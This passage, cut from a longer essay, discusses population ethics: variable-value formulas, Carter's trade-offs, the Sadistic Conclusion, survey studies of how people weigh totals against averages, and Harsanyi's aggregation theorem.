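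If *k* is 0.9, the sum is about 6.51 for ten people and almost 10 for a hundred, and it can never go above 10. Ten people with a welfare of 10 therefore score 65.1. People with a welfare of 6.5 can never score more than 65, even if there are trillions of them, so no number of such lives is better than the ten excellent ones, and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow.

The limit that prevents it also has an unwelcome effect when lives are good. With the same *k*, a trillion people at 100 score 1,000, while a hundred people at 101 score about 1,010. The commenter rejected the average view because it makes one person as good as a trillion, so he would hardly accept a theory on which a hundred people are better than a trillion if they are 1 per cent happier. With a value of *k* much closer to 1, the effect would appear only in far larger populations.

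Every view that multiplies average welfare by a function of the number of lives faces this problem. If the function has no upper limit, enough lives barely worth living will outweigh any population of excellent ones. If it has a limit, beyond some point even an enormous increase in the number of excellent lives counts for less than a slight rise in the average. Many people would prefer the second problem, since undervaluing the trillionth happy life is less disturbing than giving up all the best lives for a vast number of poor ones. But both conflict with the idea that the number of good lives really matters.

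### Carter's trade-offs

Ghatanathoah named the philosopher Alan Carter as a source for these ideas. Carter's theory is broader than Hurka's or Ng's because it can include goods other than average welfare and the number of lives. He calls these goods contributory values and holds that the more we have of one, the less a further increase in it adds to overall value.

Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*, explains the approach with an example about food, borrowed from Brian Barry. Someone with three potatoes for his main course and nothing for dessert might swap one potato for five grapes. He might want twenty grapes for the next potato, and refuse any number for the last one, because he doesn't want a meal that is all dessert. Carter thinks we often weigh moral values this way. A good environmentalist, for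 example, may think that no benefit to people could make up for a great enough loss of natural ecosystems, and that no benefit to ecosystems could make up for a great enough loss to people.

Economists draw such preferences as indifference curves, each of which joins combinations that a person finds equally good. With population on the horizontal axis and average welfare on the vertical, the curve for *A* × √*n* that passes through ten people at 10 is *A* = 31.6/√*n*. This curve falls towards zero as the population grows, so enough extra people can compensate for any fall in average welfare that leaves it above zero. The corresponding curve for Ng's formula, with *k* at 0.9, levels off at about 6.5. Carter suggests in a footnote that curves which level off can solve the Repugnant Conclusion and still avoid the faults of the average view. This works, but only if the curves level off above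 the welfare of a life barely worth living.

Carter then adds a second curve, or a surface when there are more than two values, to represent everything we could actually bring about. The best practicable outcome is the point where this frontier touches the highest indifference curve it reaches. He uses this to answer critics who think a theory with several values must give contradictory instructions. If we know how we would trade the values off, there is a definite best option. He also argues that maximising a single value will usually take us to a point on the frontier with a great deal of that value and very little of the others, which anyone who cares about the others will find unacceptable.

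Carter's answer to the critics is good, but it assumes that we already have the curves. He describes their general shape without saying how many extra lives would make up for a given fall in average welfare, and people who agree about the shape could still disagree about almost every real choice. The approach shows that it is coherent to value several things and still rank outcomes, but not that anybody has such a ranking.

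If there are more than two values, *A* and *n* may not be enough to determine how good a population is. A hundred people at 10 have the same average and the same number as fifty people at 20 and fifty at 0, so any function of *A* and *n* must score the two populations equally. Ghatanathoah counted equality as a separate good, and so has to say that the first population is better. Forethought's *The Saturation View* makes a similar point about variety. Most theories of population imply that there is nothing wrong with a world in which everybody lives the same excellent life, and may rank it above a more varied world with a slightly lower average. Anyone who disagrees values something that *A* and *n* don't measure.

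### The Sadistic Conclusion

All views on which extra lives count for less face another problem when we add good lives that are well below the average. Course notes from Pomona College (2021) describe a hundred people with welfare of 1 who are joined by another hundred at 0.4. The total rises from 100 to 140 and the average falls to 0.7. On *A* × √*n*, the score falls slightly, from 10 to 9.9. The formula therefore ranks the larger population as worse, even though the newcomers are glad to be alive and nobody else has lost anything.

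On this formula, it is sometimes better to add one person whose life is full of suffering than many people whose lives are worth living. Suppose there are a hundred people at 10, who score 100. Adding one person at −10 lowers the score to 98.5, but adding a hundred people at +1 lowers it to 77.8. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Even adding just four people at +1 lowers the score to 98.45, which is worse than adding the one person at −10.

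The same problem arises with any function that grows more slowly than the population, not only the square root. When we multiply average welfare by such a function, adding lives that are good but far enough below the average lowers the score, and adding several of them can lower it more than adding one slightly bad life would. The average view and critical-level views have the same implication. On a critical-level view where a life must have welfare above 2 to improve the world, adding one person at −10 lowers the score by 12 points, and adding a hundred people at +1 lowers it by 100.

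Defenders of such views can reply that adding poor lives to a rich population is a loss, and that a large loss of one kind can outweigh a small loss of another. But nobody bears this loss, which makes the reply less convincing. In a fixed population, average welfare can fall only if someone becomes worse off, whereas adding people can lower it without making anyone worse off. Our concern for the average probably comes from fixed populations, where it reflects what happens to particular people. If so, we have no good reason to extend that concern to cases where the average falls but nobody becomes worse off.

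Ghatanathoah saw the difficulty and suggested that we value using resources to improve the lives of people who already exist, instead of valuing a high average. Killing the unhappy doesn't improve anyone's life, and neither does creating someone who suffers slightly less than everyone else. On this proposal, adding a hundred people at +1 takes nothing away from the original hundred, unless it uses up resources that could have helped them.

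This is an improvement, but it abandons the idea that a population's value depends only on *A* and *n*. We now also have to know who existed first. We can't use the proposal to compare two populations when neither exists yet, such as the generations who would be born two centuries from now under two different energy policies. To compare those, we would have to bring back the average or use something else.

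Another response is to count extra happiness for less as the population grows but always count suffering in full. For example, we could apply *A* × √*n* to the people with good lives and then subtract all of everyone else's suffering. This solves the torture case, since creating anyone with a bad life now makes things worse, but it doesn't solve the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding the sufferer takes the score from 100 to 90, while adding a hundred people at +1 instead takes it to 77.8. The change only raises the number of mildly good lives needed to lower the score more than the sufferer does, from four to thirty-two.

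The asymmetry also creates a new problem. A population of a hundred people at 10 and one at −10 scores 90, so it is good. If the population were 400 times larger, with 40,000 happy people and 400 miserable ones, the happy people would add 2,000 and the miserable ones would subtract 4,000. The population would then be bad, although the proportion of happy to miserable lives is the same. Parfit called this kind of result the Absurd Conclusion. It implies that a world we are glad to live in would be bad if there were enough other worlds just like it.

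Theodore Sider described a view in 1991 that avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. He ranked people with good lives from the happiest down and gave full weight to the welfare of the first, a fraction *k* of full weight to the second, *k*² to the third, and so on. People with bad lives go in a separate list with its own weights. Adding a good life therefore always increases the total, and adding a bad life always reduces it. The total for lives at welfare level 0.1 also has a limit, however many there are, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion too.

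But because the happiest people get the greatest weight, the view favours inequality. If *k* is a half, two people at 10 score 10 + 5, or 15. If one has 18 and the other has 1, they score 18 + 0.5, or 18.5, even though the total has fallen from 20 to 19. On this view, we would improve the world by taking nine points from one person to give eight to someone equally well off. Sider did not accept the view, and it is hard to see how anybody who started out caring about everyone's welfare could. Like Ghatanathoah's new wording, the view also makes value depend on more than the average and the number of lives.

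### Ranking only what resources allow

We may not need to rank every imaginable population, only the ways of using the land, food and energy we have. Ghatanathoah's dialogue defends a view like this and criticises Parfit's mere addition argument, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion through steps that each look harmless. The first step adds some people whose lives are worth living, on a separate continent where they affect nobody else. The customer in the dialogue points out that these people need resources to live on. Parfit has therefore added a continent's worth of resources as well as people, and the same resources could have supported a smaller second population that lived as well as the first.

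The cable salesman's offer has the same structure. His customer usually gets 1.5 units of satisfaction for every dollar she spends. He asks her to imagine that the government gives her $50 that she can spend only on a cable package worth 10 units to her. She would rather have the package than nothing, but it doesn't follow that she should spend $50 of her own on it, since that money would bring her 75 units elsewhere.

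Ghatanathoah later illustrated the point with planets and galaxies. A planet of ten billion people with excellent lives is better than the same planet with fifteen billion lives barely worth living. A galaxy of three quadrillion lives barely worth living might be better than the planet of ten billion, because its population is so much larger. But it would waste the galaxy, which could support one quadrillion excellent lives instead, and that would be better still. Ghatanathoah allowed that a septillion lives barely worth living might be better than a quadrillion excellent ones, but held that such a population would never be the best use of its resources.

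We can check these rankings by giving excellent lives a welfare of 80 and lives barely worth living a welfare of 1. On *A* × √*n*, the planet scores 8 million with ten billion excellent lives and about 120,000 with fifteen billion barely worth living. The galaxy scores about 55 million with lives barely worth living and 2.5 billion with excellent ones, and the septillion lives barely worth living score a trillion. Ghatanathoah wanted this order, but the total view gives it too, with totals of 800 billion, 15 billion, 3 quadrillion, 80 quadrillion and a septillion respectively. The example is therefore no reason to prefer a variable-value view. It shows that with fixed resources, even someone who cares only about the total may choose excellent lives.

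Whether she does depends on how welfare varies with resources. Suppose a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of her resources, measured in multiples of what she needs for a life of zero welfare. Each doubling of her resources then raises her welfare by the same amount. If everyone has a hundred times the minimum, average welfare is about 4.6. The same resources produce the greatest total welfare when each person has about 2.7 times the minimum, so on the total view the best population is almost 37 times as large, with a welfare of 1 each. On *A* × √*n*, the best share is about 7.4 times the minimum, which means a population 13.5 times as large with a welfare of 2 each.

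On these assumptions, neither view recommends lives at the very bottom of the scale, which supports Ghatanathoah's main claim. But both recommend many more people with much lower welfare than at the start, even *A* × √*n*, which gives less weight to numbers. The model also leaves out that people produce resources. In another of Ghatanathoah's examples, a mine can yield a hundred shares of resources, each just enough to keep one person alive. A hundred people could dig by hand and produce one share each, or ten people could use machines that take fifteen shares to build and run. After meeting their own basic needs, the ten would have 75 shares left to improve their own lives or other people's. The smaller population is clearly the sensible choice here, but it may not be where more workers produce more, as they did on most farms throughout history.

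Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) also objects to comparisons that no real society could face. A standard argument against the average view is that it ranks a single person with a slightly better life above any large population with very good lives. The post replies that human beings are social animals and that a society needs a certain number of members to provide more than bare existence, so a solitary person would not have the better life the argument assumes. This is true of people, and it explains why nobody aiming at high average welfare would try to reduce humanity to one person. But the average view would still imply that one being who flourished alone was a better outcome than billions who were almost as happy.

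Critics of the dialogue made the same reply about resources. They said that Parfit's question is whether one population is better than another, and that the answer doesn't depend on whether we could produce either. One critic imagined God offering a choice of universes. The first has ten people at welfare level 10. The second has the same ten at 20 and a million more at 9.5. In the third, all of them are at 9.8. Each step raises the total a great deal, and the first also makes the original ten happier. On *A* × √*n*, the scores are 32, about 9,500 and about 9,800, so anyone who ranks universes by that formula should accept both steps, and similar offers could lead them to a vast population of lives with low welfare. The critic added that diminishing returns to numbers would stop this only if the value added by numbers had an upper limit, as it does in Ng's version.

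The same critic argued that we should care about efficiency only because it gets us more value. Ghatanathoah replied by distinguishing a better world from a more efficient one. An engine that turns 100 units of power into 50 produces more than one that turns 25 into 25, but it wastes half its input. Similarly, a vast population of poor lives might contain more value than a small population of excellent ones while making worse use of its resources. But this doesn't answer the critic's point, because if the wasteful universe really is better, and God offers it without requiring any sacrifice, the waste is no reason to refuse.

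Carter's paper supports the critics here, although his frontier of possible outcomes looks like the fixed-resources defence. He was arguing with Robin Attfield, whose environmental ethics seemed to imply that a planet with 25 billion malnourished people, their minds stunted by hunger, would be better than one with a billion who could develop their abilities fully. Attfield could reply that the Earth cannot support 25 billion people. Carter objected that a theory that avoids a terrible conclusion only because of how the world happens to be avoids it for the wrong reason. In his own theory, the frontier marks which outcomes are available, while the indifference curves rank all outcomes, including unreachable ones.

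Someone who wants only practical guidance might not need to rank every possible population. One participant in the discussion suggested plotting each population of equally happy people as a point on a graph of numbers against welfare. If resources confine us to a fixed frontier, we need only rank the points along it, which is easy to do without running into a paradox. The participant added that this works only as long as the frontier does not move.

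Many large decisions change the amount of resources available. For example, a distant place might support people only in poor conditions and produce nothing worth shipping home, so we couldn't use its resources without settling people there. Another participant asked about a button that creates one unit of resources and a million people who live on it, with lives barely worth living. Ghatanathoah admitted that the argument in the dialogue didn't rule out pressing the button, and said that the Repugnant Conclusion was perhaps only "99.9% dead". Ghatanathoah would probably not press it, but didn't know whether the reason was a moral one not yet put into words or just selfishness.

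The same question has an odd answer under *A* × √*n*. Suppose a world has ten billion people at 80, and each press of the button adds a million lives at 1. Pressing it once lowers the score slightly and so makes the world worse, but pressing it 63 million times makes the world better than it was at the start.

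## How people weigh totals and averages when asked

Formulas such as *A* × √*n* are meant to match the judgements of one commenter and a few philosophers, who may not be typical. Economists and psychologists have put similar choices to larger groups. The answers can show whether people judge populations by the total alone, the average alone or some mixture, and whether they keep their answers after some thought. But no choice between populations can show whether somebody values the total itself or only the average and the number of lives.

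The economist Dean Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people*, found that many participants, though not all, preferred a larger population of good lives when it lowered the average little or not at all. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) gives the details of his studies. In three of them, people chose between smaller populations with higher average incomes and larger ones with lower average incomes, and gave weight to both size and income. In another, they ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people whose lives were bad, good or excellent. The larger population was preferred by 46 per cent when the lives were excellent and 35 per cent when they were merely good, while 69 per cent preferred the smaller population when the lives were bad. The average view requires indifference to size when the quality of life is the same,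 but only 12 per cent were indifferent. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so part of the reluctance to add good lives probably came from worry about crowding.

### Larger populations and happier ones

Caviola and colleagues tried to remove that worry. They paid Americans online to compare imaginary civilisations that each had several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources, and they excluded anyone who didn't accept these assumptions.

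In one experiment, 789 participants compared pairs of civilisations that were equally happy or equally unhappy, but one had ten times as many inhabitants as the other. They answered the question "If only one civilization could come into existence, which would you prefer?" on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference. They leaned towards the larger happy civilisation, and more strongly towards the smaller unhappy one. When answers are scored so that higher numbers favour the better total, the means were 4.39 for happy civilisations and 5.36 for unhappy ones. These are 0.23 standard deviations above the midpoint, a small effect, and 0.91 above it, a large effect.

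Participants were therefore not just averaging, but some of their preference for larger happy populations had little to do with happiness. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 (5.12), but they also preferred the larger population when every life was neutral (4.65) and total welfare was zero at either size. When the choice was between one billion and ten billion people, they preferred the smaller population whether the lives were happy or neutral. The median participant thought that a happy civilisation should ideally have 1.5 million people and, oddly, that an unhappy one should have a hundred rather than none. Many seem to have preferred civilisations of moderate size, and some still mentioned overcrowding.

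The next experiment, with 825 participants, kept the total fixed. A civilisation of 4,000 people at +60 has the same total happiness as one of 6,000 at +40, but participants strongly preferred the first, with a mean of 2.28, which is 1.21 standard deviations from the midpoint. When the levels were −60 and −40, they preferred the 6,000 people who suffered less. The mean was 2.34, and its distance from the midpoint works out at about 1.5 standard deviations. (The paper gives the effect size as 2.34, apparently repeating the mean.)

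A critical-level view would explain the first preference but not the second, because on that view every extra life at −40 is a further loss. The second could instead come from thinking that suffering at −60 is more than one and a half times as bad as suffering at −40. Someone who thinks this will choose the 6,000 people even if they don't care about averages.

Fewer than half the participants recognised that the two totals were equal. About a third, when asked to calculate a total, gave the happiness level of a single person without multiplying it by the number of people. Participants still tended to choose the higher average when Caviola and colleagues excluded everyone who had made a mistake, so these mistakes alone don't seem to explain the choice.

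### When the better average has the worse total

In two further experiments, participants compared two populations, one with the better average and the other with the better total. The first experiment had 461 participants and paired a thousand people at level 100 with a much larger population at a lower level. The second had 482 and paired a thousand people at level 100 with the same population plus another thousand at a lower level. In both, some participants considered happy populations and others unhappy ones, for whom all the levels were negative. Caviola and colleagues told half of each group to follow their first gut reaction and the other half to think long and hard. The table gives the mean answers on a scale from 1, favouring the better average, to 7, favouring the better total.

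| Alternative to 1,000 people at 100 | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| A million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| A billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
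| 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

Participants were willing to give up only a little average happiness for a hundred times as many people. On average they were roughly indifferent between a thousand people at 100 and a hundred thousand at 70. For *A* × *n*ᵖ to score those two populations equally, *p* has to be about 0.08, so population size counted for far less than in the square-root formula. Even with that small weight, the formula ranks the billion people at 50 well above the thousand at 100, whereas participants leaned towards the thousand. A function with an upper limit, like Ng's, fits these answers better.

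Though it fits the group, it may not fit any individual participant. In the second of these experiments, when the extra thousand were at 10 or −10, 40 per cent of participants gave the most extreme answer in favour of the average and 7 per cent gave the most extreme answer in favour of the total. An anonymous referee raised the same objection to the whole paper, arguing that the average of several moral positions need not be the position of any actual person. The referee's evaluation was one of two that David Reinstein summarised for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research.

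The bottom rows for unhappy populations show how the public responded to the torture case. Participants had to say whether a world with a thousand people in extreme misery would be better if it also contained another thousand who suffered slightly less. The mean answer leaned towards yes at all three levels, even when the added people were at −90 on a scale where −100 was the worst suffering imaginable.

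Reflection moved people slightly towards the total. In each of the two experiments, the instruction to think hard accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. In the experiment with the extra thousand, it shifted answers by 0.30 standard deviations for happy populations and by 0.21 for unhappy ones, though the second shift was not statistically significant. Participants who had reflected on the unhappy populations still leaned towards adding the sufferers. We can't tell from the experiments why reflection had any effect. Some participants may have noticed what they were endorsing, and others may have taken the instruction, next to a page of numbers, as a hint to multiply.

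### The same pattern within a single life

People do something similar when they judge one person's life. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked participants to rate short descriptions of lives. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than one that continued for some further, mildly pleasant years. Diener and his colleagues called this the James Dean Effect, after the film star who died young. Conversely, a terrible life seemed more desirable if it continued for some further, moderately bad years, an effect they named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Participants paid hardly any attention to the length of the lives.

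Both results follow if participants judged each life by its average quality. But the extra years also changed how the lives ended, and Diener and his colleagues thought that participants gave the ending heavy weight. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (2009) extends that explanation to events after a person's death, which can't alter the average quality of the years she lived. Moving the mild years to the middle of the life could separate the two explanations. The rating should still fall if people are averaging, but not if only the ending matters. Endings can't explain the answers about extra happy and unhappy people, because a population has no ending.

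### Two values or a mistake

On one reading of these results, people care about both the average quality of lives and the number of good lives, and they trade one off against the other. If so, we would expect them to prefer a larger number of happy people when the average is fixed and a higher average when the total is fixed, as they mostly did. We would also expect them to keep these preferences once they understand the arithmetic, and to give much the same answers however we put the question.

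On the other reading, people average by mistake. We often neglect quantity when we judge things one at a time. In a well-known survey, people would pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as 200,000. Someone who sees only one of those numbers has little to compare it with. This doesn't fully explain the averaging that Caviola and colleagues found, because they always showed people both populations side by side. But people can still make other mistakes when they compare options directly. In another experiment, they preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, apparently because they attended to the proportion, and this preference weakened when they reflected.

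Caviola and colleagues suggest that the mistake might also arise because the average is easier to see. A description like "4,000 people at +60" gives it directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants also favoured the average when they had to work it out, with half the population at 100 and half at 10.

Another possible explanation is that people replace a hard question about a population with an easier one about a single life containing the same mixture of happiness and suffering. In an earlier experiment with 474 people, participants said that the existence of a population made up of extremely happy and extremely unhappy people would be a good thing only if about 76 per cent of them were happy. When asked instead how much of each person's life would have to be happy, they said 75 per cent. Rawls accused utilitarians of treating a society as if it were one person, and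 if this explanation is right, the same habit leads other people towards the average view.

The best evidence that people favour the better average by mistake comes from a question at the end of the experiment with the extra thousand. Caviola and colleagues asked whether it is good or bad for new people to come into existence when they are less happy, or less unhappy, than the existing average. Participants said on the whole that it is good to create the happy people (4.85 out of 7) and bad to create the unhappy ones (3.31). About a third of those who had considered unhappy populations gave this answer after favouring the better average in the concrete choices, as did 27 per cent of those who had considered happy populations. In another experiment, with 369 participants, people thought it was good to add one extremely happy person to a world of ten billion neutral lives. That raises the average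 by a hundred-millionth of a point, which is too little to be much of a reason for thinking the addition good.

This is awkward for the first reading but doesn't refute it. The direct question was about adding people, whereas the concrete ones were about comparing two separate civilisations. Some participants may have considered which civilisation they would rather be born into, and the average is the right measure for that if they could turn out to be anyone. In the experiment with equal totals, the preference for a higher average also held among participants who had done every calculation correctly.

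People's answers may also depend as much on what they think of as on what they value. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked Americans to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone. Anyone who values the number of good future lives has a reason to think that the step from killing most people to killing everyone is by far the worst. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 19 per cent of a control group thought so, compared with 67 per cent of a separate group to whom the researchers described a very good long-term future.

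No study yet separates the two readings. A better test would tell participants what their choices imply and let them revise those choices. Stijn Bruers, the other evaluator for The Unjournal, proposed a similar test that would add a third population to the choice, explain the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, and check whether people still preferred the population they first chose. Reinstein reported that his searches had found no follow-up to the 2022 experiments.

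### From what people think to what is good

Survey results don't entail anything about what is valuable. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey on which newborn babies should get scarce treatment, states the usual view that such results can still contribute to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit. Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) point out in *Concrete Over Abstract* that when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, we may refine the principle or change our minds about the case.

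The Unjournal's anonymous referee doubted that the answers deserve even this role, because nobody has experience of choosing between populations and participants may have given the answer they thought proper, or one close to random. Yet the same referee concludes in *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) that ordinary people "resist purely arithmetic approaches to population welfare". These claims are hard to reconcile, since answers that are noise are not evidence of resistance either. People answering at random also would not have responded so regularly to changes in the happiness of the larger population.

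*Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* suggests that surprising public opinion can at least prompt philosophers to check their reasoning. In the case of the extra sufferers, the public's own answers were inconsistent. Participants leaned towards adding a thousand people in near-torture when they compared two populations, but on average they called it bad to create such people when asked directly. About a third of them gave answers that conflict in this way, so the results give the average view very little support.

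The preference for a thousand people at 100 over a billion at 50 is harder to dismiss. It weakened with reflection but did not go away, and many philosophers share it. A defender of the total view can attribute it to our inability to imagine a billion lives, and the bird study gives that explanation some support. But that inability should apply to unhappy lives too, and in the experiment with equal averages, people objected more strongly to extra misery as the populations grew. So a general difficulty with large numbers can't explain why people gave so little weight to extra happy lives.

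## Arguments that the total is basic

People's judgements about whole populations depend heavily on how we frame the question, so many philosophers and economists have looked for more general principles. Some concern risk, others fairness or people whom a choice doesn't affect. Several of these principles lead to adding up welfare.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, does not establish the total view. It says that an agent with coherent preferences acts as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The critic who raised the replacement problem in 2012 thought that people move from this to total utilitarianism because both involve "utility". But the theory doesn't restrict what the function measures. A rational agent can prefer a trillion ecstatic superhumans to a septillion subsistence farmers, or the reverse. An agent who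 maximised the expected value of *A* × √*n* would also have a utility function. An argument that overall good is the sum of welfare needs further premises connecting what is good overall with what is good for each person.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi supplied such premises in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Economists had by then largely abandoned the idea that social welfare is a sum of measurable individual utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed that social welfare could be any function of economic and social conditions, and that each of us chooses the function's form according to our own values. Harsanyi argued that a few modest principles about risk leave us much less choice.

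Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the theorem with an example about fruit. The theorem has three premises. The first is that what is good for each person under risk obeys expected utility theory, and the second is that what is good overall does too. The third, ex-ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

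Suppose a banana is the best thing Ann or Bob could get, with a utility of 1, and a coconut is the worst, with a utility of 0. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, its utility for her is 0.6. Let a strawberry's utility for Bob be 0.8. We set overall goodness at 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts. Suppose also that it is 0.5 when one gets a banana and the other a coconut, whoever gets the banana. How good is it to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

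We first work out what each fruit is worth on its own. If Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, Ann does just as well as she would with a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By the Pareto premise, this outcome is worth 60 per cent of 0.5, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.4.

We can find the value of the apple and the strawberry together by comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so the tosses are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. The second toss is worth half of 0.3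 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.35. The first is worth half the value of the apple and the strawberry together, because two coconuts have a value of 0. The apple and the strawberry together are therefore worth 0.7, which is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8.

The same reasoning applies to any number of people, and overall value is always a weighted sum of their individual utilities. Addition across chances comes from the laws of probability, and the Pareto premise extends it to people. If we also assume that it makes no difference who has which level of welfare, everyone's utility gets the same weight.

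Someone who cares about equality will object to the comparison of the coin tosses. When Ann and Bob win or lose together, they end up roughly equal, but in the other toss one of them always gets a coconut while the other gets something much better. An egalitarian may therefore think the tosses are not equally good, even though neither Ann nor Bob has reason to prefer one of them. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto premise for prospects. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against such a person.

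### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem applies to outcomes in which the same people exist. Total and average utility always rank such outcomes in the same order, so the theorem gives us no reason to prefer one measure to the other. It also doesn't supply the fixed zero that the total view needs when the number of people varies. We gave coconuts a utility of 0 only because they were the worst fruit available, and Ann's life might be very good even on a day when she gets one.

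Some people nonetheless use the theorem to draw conclusions about how many people should exist. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* suggests, based mostly on Harsanyi, that our highest moral calling might be to maximise the number of people who will ever exist. That requires a further premise. One way to supply it is to treat never existing as an outcome for a possible person, with a utility of zero. The Pareto premise then also covers possible people, and the theorem yields the total. But people who doubt the total view usually deny that never being born is bad for anyone, so they have no reason to accept this premise.

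Harsanyi's other argument leads to average rather than total utility. He asked what a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer if she had an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. She maximises her expected utility, which is the mean of everyone's utilities, as Harsanyi pointed out in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. She would therefore choose a society of ten people at 10 over one of twenty at 7, although the larger society has the higher total, 140 against 100. John Rawls later made a similar idea famous, but his observer is not allowed to use probabilities and chooses the society whose worst-off members do best.

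Her answer changes if she has a chance of not existing. Suppose she could turn out to be any of a thousand possible people, and those who are never born get zero. Her expected utility is 0.1 if ten people exist with a utility of 10 each, and 0.14 if twenty exist with 7 each, so she now prefers the larger society. John Quiggin, who wrote the Crooked Timber post against the Repugnant Conclusion, replies that there is no way to include the infinitely many people who could exist but never will. If the pool were infinite, her chance of being born would be zero in either society. A defender can use a finite pool, and its size doesn't affect which society she prefers as long as it is the same for both. But impartiality between people doesn't settle whether to include the unborn, and that choice determines whether she ranks societies by total or average utility.

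Quiggin also has a more direct argument. A family considering another child can compare a future in which the child exists and counts equally with everyone else to one in which only the present members exist and count. He thinks it makes no sense to give the child weight in the future where she doesn't exist. If everyone would be better off in the smaller family, the family should stay small. That is plausible, but it is much weaker than the average view, which also opposes having a happy child who would be slightly less happy than the others, even if her birth would not make them worse off.

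Another argument for the average treats other people the way we treat our own possible futures. In Goetz's *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Betty and Veronica live in a nursing home. You have one balloon to give away each day, and neither of them remembers who got the last one. Veronica likes balloons slightly more. If you maximise expected utility, you will give her the balloon every day and never draw lots. Goetz concludes that we must either accept this indifference to equality or stop equating rationality with maximising expected utility. Commenters replied that the argument depends on the independence axiom, which implies that anyone who prefers *A* to *B* must also prefer *A* with *C* added to *B* with *C* added. This is much less obvious when *C* is another person than when it is another possible outcome of a gamble. Someone who cares about the gap between the best off and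 the worst off may prefer *A* to *B* but reverse that preference when the same person joins both groups.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept that Harsanyi derived a sum, but object that it may not be a sum of welfare. His numbers represent people's preferences between gambles or, in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, which gambles are better for them. We found the number for Ann's apple by asking what chance of a banana would be equally good for her. That chance depends on both how much good the apple does her and how much risk is reasonable.

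Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her welfare. A certain welfare of 5 has a utility of about 2.24, while an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of about 1.58. For two people, total utility is about 4.47 if both are at 5 and 3.16 if one is at 10 and the other at 0, although total welfare is 10 in both cases. Ranking outcomes by total utility in this way satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but it is a form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, rather than utilitarianism.

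The theorem does connect the two questions, since anyone who accepts its premises and is neutral towards risk in welfare must be a utilitarian. But risk-neutrality is hard to believe. It implies that, for somebody with a good life, a coin toss that would either double her welfare or wipe it out is no worse than keeping the welfare she has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that risk-neutrality might gain some support from the fact that, on Harsanyi's premises, everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality is the symmetrical one. That is a weak reason to think that losing all of one's welfare is no worse than doubling it is good.

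Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether welfare had a definite scale in the first place. She compares welfare to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to height, volume or the area of a face. Similarly, we may know which of two lives is better without there being a fact about how much better it is. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a reasonable way to make "how much better" precise, not confusing his numbers with welfare. Other ways include asking how many years in poor health are as good as one year in better health, or counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice.

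This is a good defence of Harsanyi, but it creates a problem for anyone who thinks the total is basic. If welfare has no definite scale until we choose one, neither does the total, and two reasonable scales might rank the same pair of outcomes differently. It is then hard to see why we should care about the total for its own sake rather than about how well each person's life goes.

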